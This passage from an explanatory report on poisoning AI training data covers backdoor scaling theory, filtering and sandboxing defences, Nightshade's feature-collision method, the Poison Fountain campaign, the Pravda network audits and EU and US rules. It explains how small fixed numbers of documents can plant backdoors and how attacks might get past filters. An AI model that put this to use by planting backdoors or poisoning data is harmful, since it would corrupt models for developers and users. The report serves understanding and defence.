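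The first term is the lost information and the second is the damage from the poison. The number $q$ describes how rare the extreme examples are, and $K$ and $C'$ are constants. The best cut-off $\tau$ balances the two terms. It is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$, and the remaining error is proportional to $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, the error is instead proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

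For $q = 2$, these exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 would then cut the damage by a factor of 10 when examples are scarce and 100 when they are plentiful, compared with 10,000 under the simple theory. A single poisoned example can dominate a feature that few clean examples share when data is scarce, but the clean examples outweigh it when data is plentiful.

This is consistent with the result on 250 documents. If an attacker adds the same number of documents to larger and larger corpora, $\varepsilon$ shrinks and the general damage disappears, but a backdoor can survive because almost no clean text counteracts it. This suits an attacker who wants the model to pass ordinary tests.

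The mathematics is exact only for the simplified model, a form of linear regression. Halder and colleagues hypothesise that training length acts as the cut-off in a language model. They used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies and say that the behaviour at very low rates needs more experiments.

### Defences that do not depend on the share

If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter has to remove almost all the poison to stop the attack. A filter that catches 95% of poisoned documents leaves 250 out of 5,000, so an attacker who needs 250 can supply 20 times as many. Supplying more documents takes more work and makes the attack easier to notice, but the attack is still possible, and the developer has to filter a corpus that keeps growing.

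Searching the corpus for strange strings could reveal a rare trigger but not one made of ordinary words, and real web text also contains many harmless oddities. Souly and colleagues also cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), in whose work a model learned the attacker's response to a prompt that never appeared in the training data, so a search for that prompt would find nothing.

For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what the model is about to do. Whatever the trigger looks like, the attack succeeds only if the computer runs the command. Developers can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. The researchers did not test these measures against their own attack. A person who has approved hundreds of harmless commands might approve the malicious one too, so restricting what the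 agent can do is probably safer than relying on confirmation alone.

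## Poisoning attempts outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves and then tested the model. Outside the laboratory, people who plant poison usually cannot see the training set, and the companies that can seldom publish what it contains. So it is much easier to find out who posted what than whether a model was trained on it or changed as a result. Bursztein's account of spammers sending false reports to Gmail is unusual because it comes from the target, but even he does not say whether the attempts worked.

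### Nightshade

Nightshade is a free program from the University of Chicago that artists can run on their pictures before posting them. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observe that an image generator may learn from billions of pictures but usually has only thousands for any one subject, so someone who wants to corrupt what it produces for the word "dog" has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs.

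The crude way to do this is to post pictures of cats with the caption "dog", which a person or a filter could notice. Nightshade instead starts with a real picture of a dog, $x$, and searches for a small change $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ D\big(F(x+\delta),\, F(x_a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < p$$

Here $x_a$ is a picture of a cat, $F$ turns a picture into the features that a generator learns from, $D$ is a distance, and $p$ limits how visible the change may be. This attack uses feature collision, which earlier gave a dog the features of a fish, but it targets a word instead of a single photograph. The altered picture still looks like a dog and its caption is accurate, so it is clean-label poison. A generator trained on enough such pictures draws cats when asked for dogs.

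Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 poisoned images could control what SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model, generated for one prompt. The damage spread to related subjects, and poisoning a moderate number of separate prompts made the model worse at all of them.

The researchers tested only models that they had trained or updated themselves. For SDXL, this meant further training on about 100,000 pictures, so 100 poisoned pictures would be 0.1% of the total. A company that trains a new generator on billions of pictures would have many more clean pictures of dogs to offset the poisoned ones, so 100 might not be enough for a common subject, though rare subjects would be easier to poison.

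Artists took up Nightshade quickly, with 250,000 downloads in the first five days. By mid-2025, Nightshade and its sister program Glaze, which disguises an artist's style, had almost nine million downloads between them, according to the University of Cambridge. Nobody knows how many altered pictures those users posted. The pictures' effects would add up only if they led a model to associate the same word with roughly the same wrong kind of image.

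The Cambridge figure comes from an announcement of *LightShed*, a way to undo the protection. Because anyone can run Nightshade, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) could make their own poisoned examples. They trained a model to recognise the changes, then removed those changes from other protected pictures. Their detector found 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones.

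If a developer used such a detector and it worked as well on the open web, artists would have to post 500,000 protected pictures of one subject for 100 to get past it (100 / 0.0002). A new version of Nightshade might evade the detector for a while, but the developer could then use that version to make new training examples for the detector. MediaNama (2024) reports that Nightshade's creators warned that the tool was unlikely to stay effective over long periods and that its changes show more on pictures with flat colours.

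Developers also gain an advantage over time, because they can clean an old collection with a newer program, while artists cannot recall a picture that somebody has already copied. Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's makers, argued in an interview with the University of Chicago (2024) that artists can replace old pictures on their websites with protected ones, because companies need fresh data for each new model. This would add more poisoned pictures to later crawls but would not remove the unprotected copies from earlier ones.

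There is no public evidence that Nightshade has changed a commercial image generator. Zhao said some people at AI companies were unhappy about the tools and many others supported them, but he did not name an affected model. A company would have good reason not to disclose such damage, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none occurred.

Nightshade could also achieve its purpose without changing any model. Heather Zheng, who developed it with Zhao, described the aim as making unlicensed pictures so expensive to clean that companies would rather pay for licenses. LightShed also makes this plan less likely to work, since a cheap and accurate detector would keep cleaning costs low.

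### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a campaign that asks website owners to help damage language models. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (12 January 2026), owners are meant to add links to pages of incorrect or harmful material, so that the crawlers that collect text for AI companies follow them. The article attributes the project to people who work in AI development. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes a report by The Register whose anonymous source works for a major US technology company.

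Red Hot Cyber states that the material ends up in training sets and makes models less accurate, but gives no evidence of either. A crawler may well have downloaded some of it, but the text would then have to get through the developer's filters. Anyone can request samples of the campaign's material, so a developer could use them to train a filter to recognise it.

According to the report that Briefly quotes, the campaign was inspired by the study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. That study is poor support for the plan, because Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, and that kind of damage depends on the poisoned share of the data. Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 11 trillion tokens would take 11 billion tokens, or 11 million pages of 1,000 tokens each, all of which would have to survive filtering. A few hundred bad pages could still mislead a model about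 an obscure subject that hardly anybody else writes about.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that publish pro-Russian stories in dozens of languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites write nothing themselves and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, gives the scale as 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed at 49 countries. (The AI Incident Database keeps a copy of the text, and the article count comes from the American Sunlight Project, a research group.)

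The American Sunlight Project suggested in February 2025 that the sites were meant for chatbots rather than people. Their low traffic is some evidence for this. The Decoder cites data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. But ordinary propaganda that failed to find readers would also have low traffic, so this does not establish the motive.

A chatbot may find a Pravda story through live search or have been trained on it, but only the second case is data poisoning. The popular term "LLM grooming" is used for both. Sadeghi, a co-author of the NewsGuard audit, applies it to material that AI systems retrieve and combine, while Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* describes propaganda embedded in a model by training.

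The same confusion appears in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a writer who put up a web page naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. They almost certainly found the page through live search, not training, because companies do not train and release new models overnight.

### Two audits with different answers

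NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and found that about a third of the answers repeated them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure a few weeks later. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) contained a link to a Pravda site.

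The links depended heavily on what the researchers asked:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Five from the NewsGuard audit | 160 | 14 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five on obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot's search returns whatever is available. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation. These differences could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%.

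Their own sample of 416 answers comes from only 13 prompts, and three of the four chatbots rarely changed their verdict when asked again, so the evidence is closer to 52 separate results (one for each prompt and chatbot). The low figure is also an average across chatbots with very different results. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers and accounted for 14 of the 21 cases.

Nearly all the Pravda links, however, came from Copilot, and only four answers used one to support a false claim. In the other 17 false answers, the chatbots may have repeated claims from their training data or other websites, or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because they tested the public versions of the chatbots, which are connected to search engines. They acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out invention, though it is less likely because several chatbots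 supported the same false claims.

Data voids are also compatible with a deliberate campaign, because someone who wants to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* concedes that people may create some voids on purpose, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting them. Lawfare argues that some stories enter search results after being widely repeated, while others result from direct attempts to corrupt AI systems. The audit is good evidence that the network had little influence on common questions in April 2025, but much weaker evidence about what the network's operators intended.

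In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published another check, which it called anecdotal (UTS, 2025). It found no Pravda links, and ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories. The network may have lost influence, or the companies may have blocked its sites after the publicity.

None of this establishes whether Pravda articles changed a model through training. The network has millions of articles on the open web, so at least one crawl has very probably collected some. A developer could test their effect by training two small models on the same corpus, one with the network's 150 domains removed, and comparing the models' answers with search turned off. Outsiders could at least look for the domains in open collections such as Dolma 3. NewsGuard did not publish its results for individual chatbots, so readers cannot compare the chatbots that relied on search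 with those that did not.

### Protest, self-defence and third parties

Zhao argues that poisoning is self-defence because artists have no other remedy. They can put their names on a company's opt-out list, but they have no technical way to prove that the company ignored it, and smaller companies may not offer a list. Zheng adds that Nightshade won't harm developers who pay for pictures or don't use them.

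*Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes crawlers that send so many requests that they occasionally knock a website offline. Some site owners use iocaine, a free program, to feed these crawlers nonsense text, hoping to make them too expensive to run. The owners mainly want the crawlers to go away, so whether a model ever trains on the nonsense matters less to them.

Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that critics of Nightshade have compared it to illegal hacking. The comparison is strained, because the artist does not break into anyone's computer and the developer chooses to copy the picture. A better objection is that poisoning may harm someone other than the developer. Someone who asks a poisoned generator for a dog and gets a cat loses little, but faulty program code or false medical information could harm people who had no part in collecting the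 data. Large companies can also afford to clean their data more easily than a university group that downloads the same public collection.

The technique works equally well for people with worse motives. In an interview with Shawn Shan, Nightshade's lead developer, The Markup (2023) raised an example from the Nightshade paper in which a carmaker uses the method to make a generator draw its cars whenever someone asks for "luxury cars". Shan agreed that there were probably many uses and that people had misused copyright protections before, but said that artists currently had very limited power.

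How far the self-defence argument applies to Poison Fountain depends on the campaign's aims. The campaign opens its statement of purpose by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns about the dangers of AI. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, one user took the project for a kind of copy protection that gives real data to companies that pay and poison to those that steal. Another replied that the site did not read that way and that the project seemed simply to be fighting AI as a threat. A third thought that making AI worse, even temporarily, would allow time for "real action".

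Poisoning meant as copy protection harms users only as a side effect, which a company can prevent by paying for the material. Poisoning meant to slow AI down works only if it makes models noticeably worse for users, and that is much harder to call self-defence. In either case, a site owner could reduce the harm by listing the poisoned pages in robots.txt, the file that specifies which pages crawlers should not visit. Crawlers that comply with the file would then never collect the poison.

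### What developers have to do

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly names data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and makes no exception for attempts made in protest. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data and of any ready-made components used in training.

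Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, and to consider where it came from. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Neither article prescribes a particular defence or a tolerable poison rate, so activation clustering, for example, would not be enough on its own to comply and is not necessarily required.

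These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An image generator or general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it learned from the open web, so even after those dates the two articles would not directly cover most of the models these campaigns target.

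The main US document on the subject is voluntary guidance issued jointly by US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, which encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) warns organisations not to assume that web-scale datasets are clean. It recommends using authoritative sources where possible, checking a dataset before accepting it, and recording its origin and every later change in a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. It also advises developers to publish or check cryptographic hashes and to digitally sign each version of a dataset. It recommends the same care with user feedback as with other training data, which would apply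 to the thumbs-up ratings that chatbots collect.

Hashes and signatures can expose an image replaced at an expired web address, but not a Nightshade picture or a Pravda article, because these are already poisoned when the developer first downloads and signs them. To catch these, the guidance relies on inspecting the data beforehand "as much as possible". It also suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify their datasets and models free of known compromised data, but a supplier could honestly certify a dataset containing poison that nobody has discovered.
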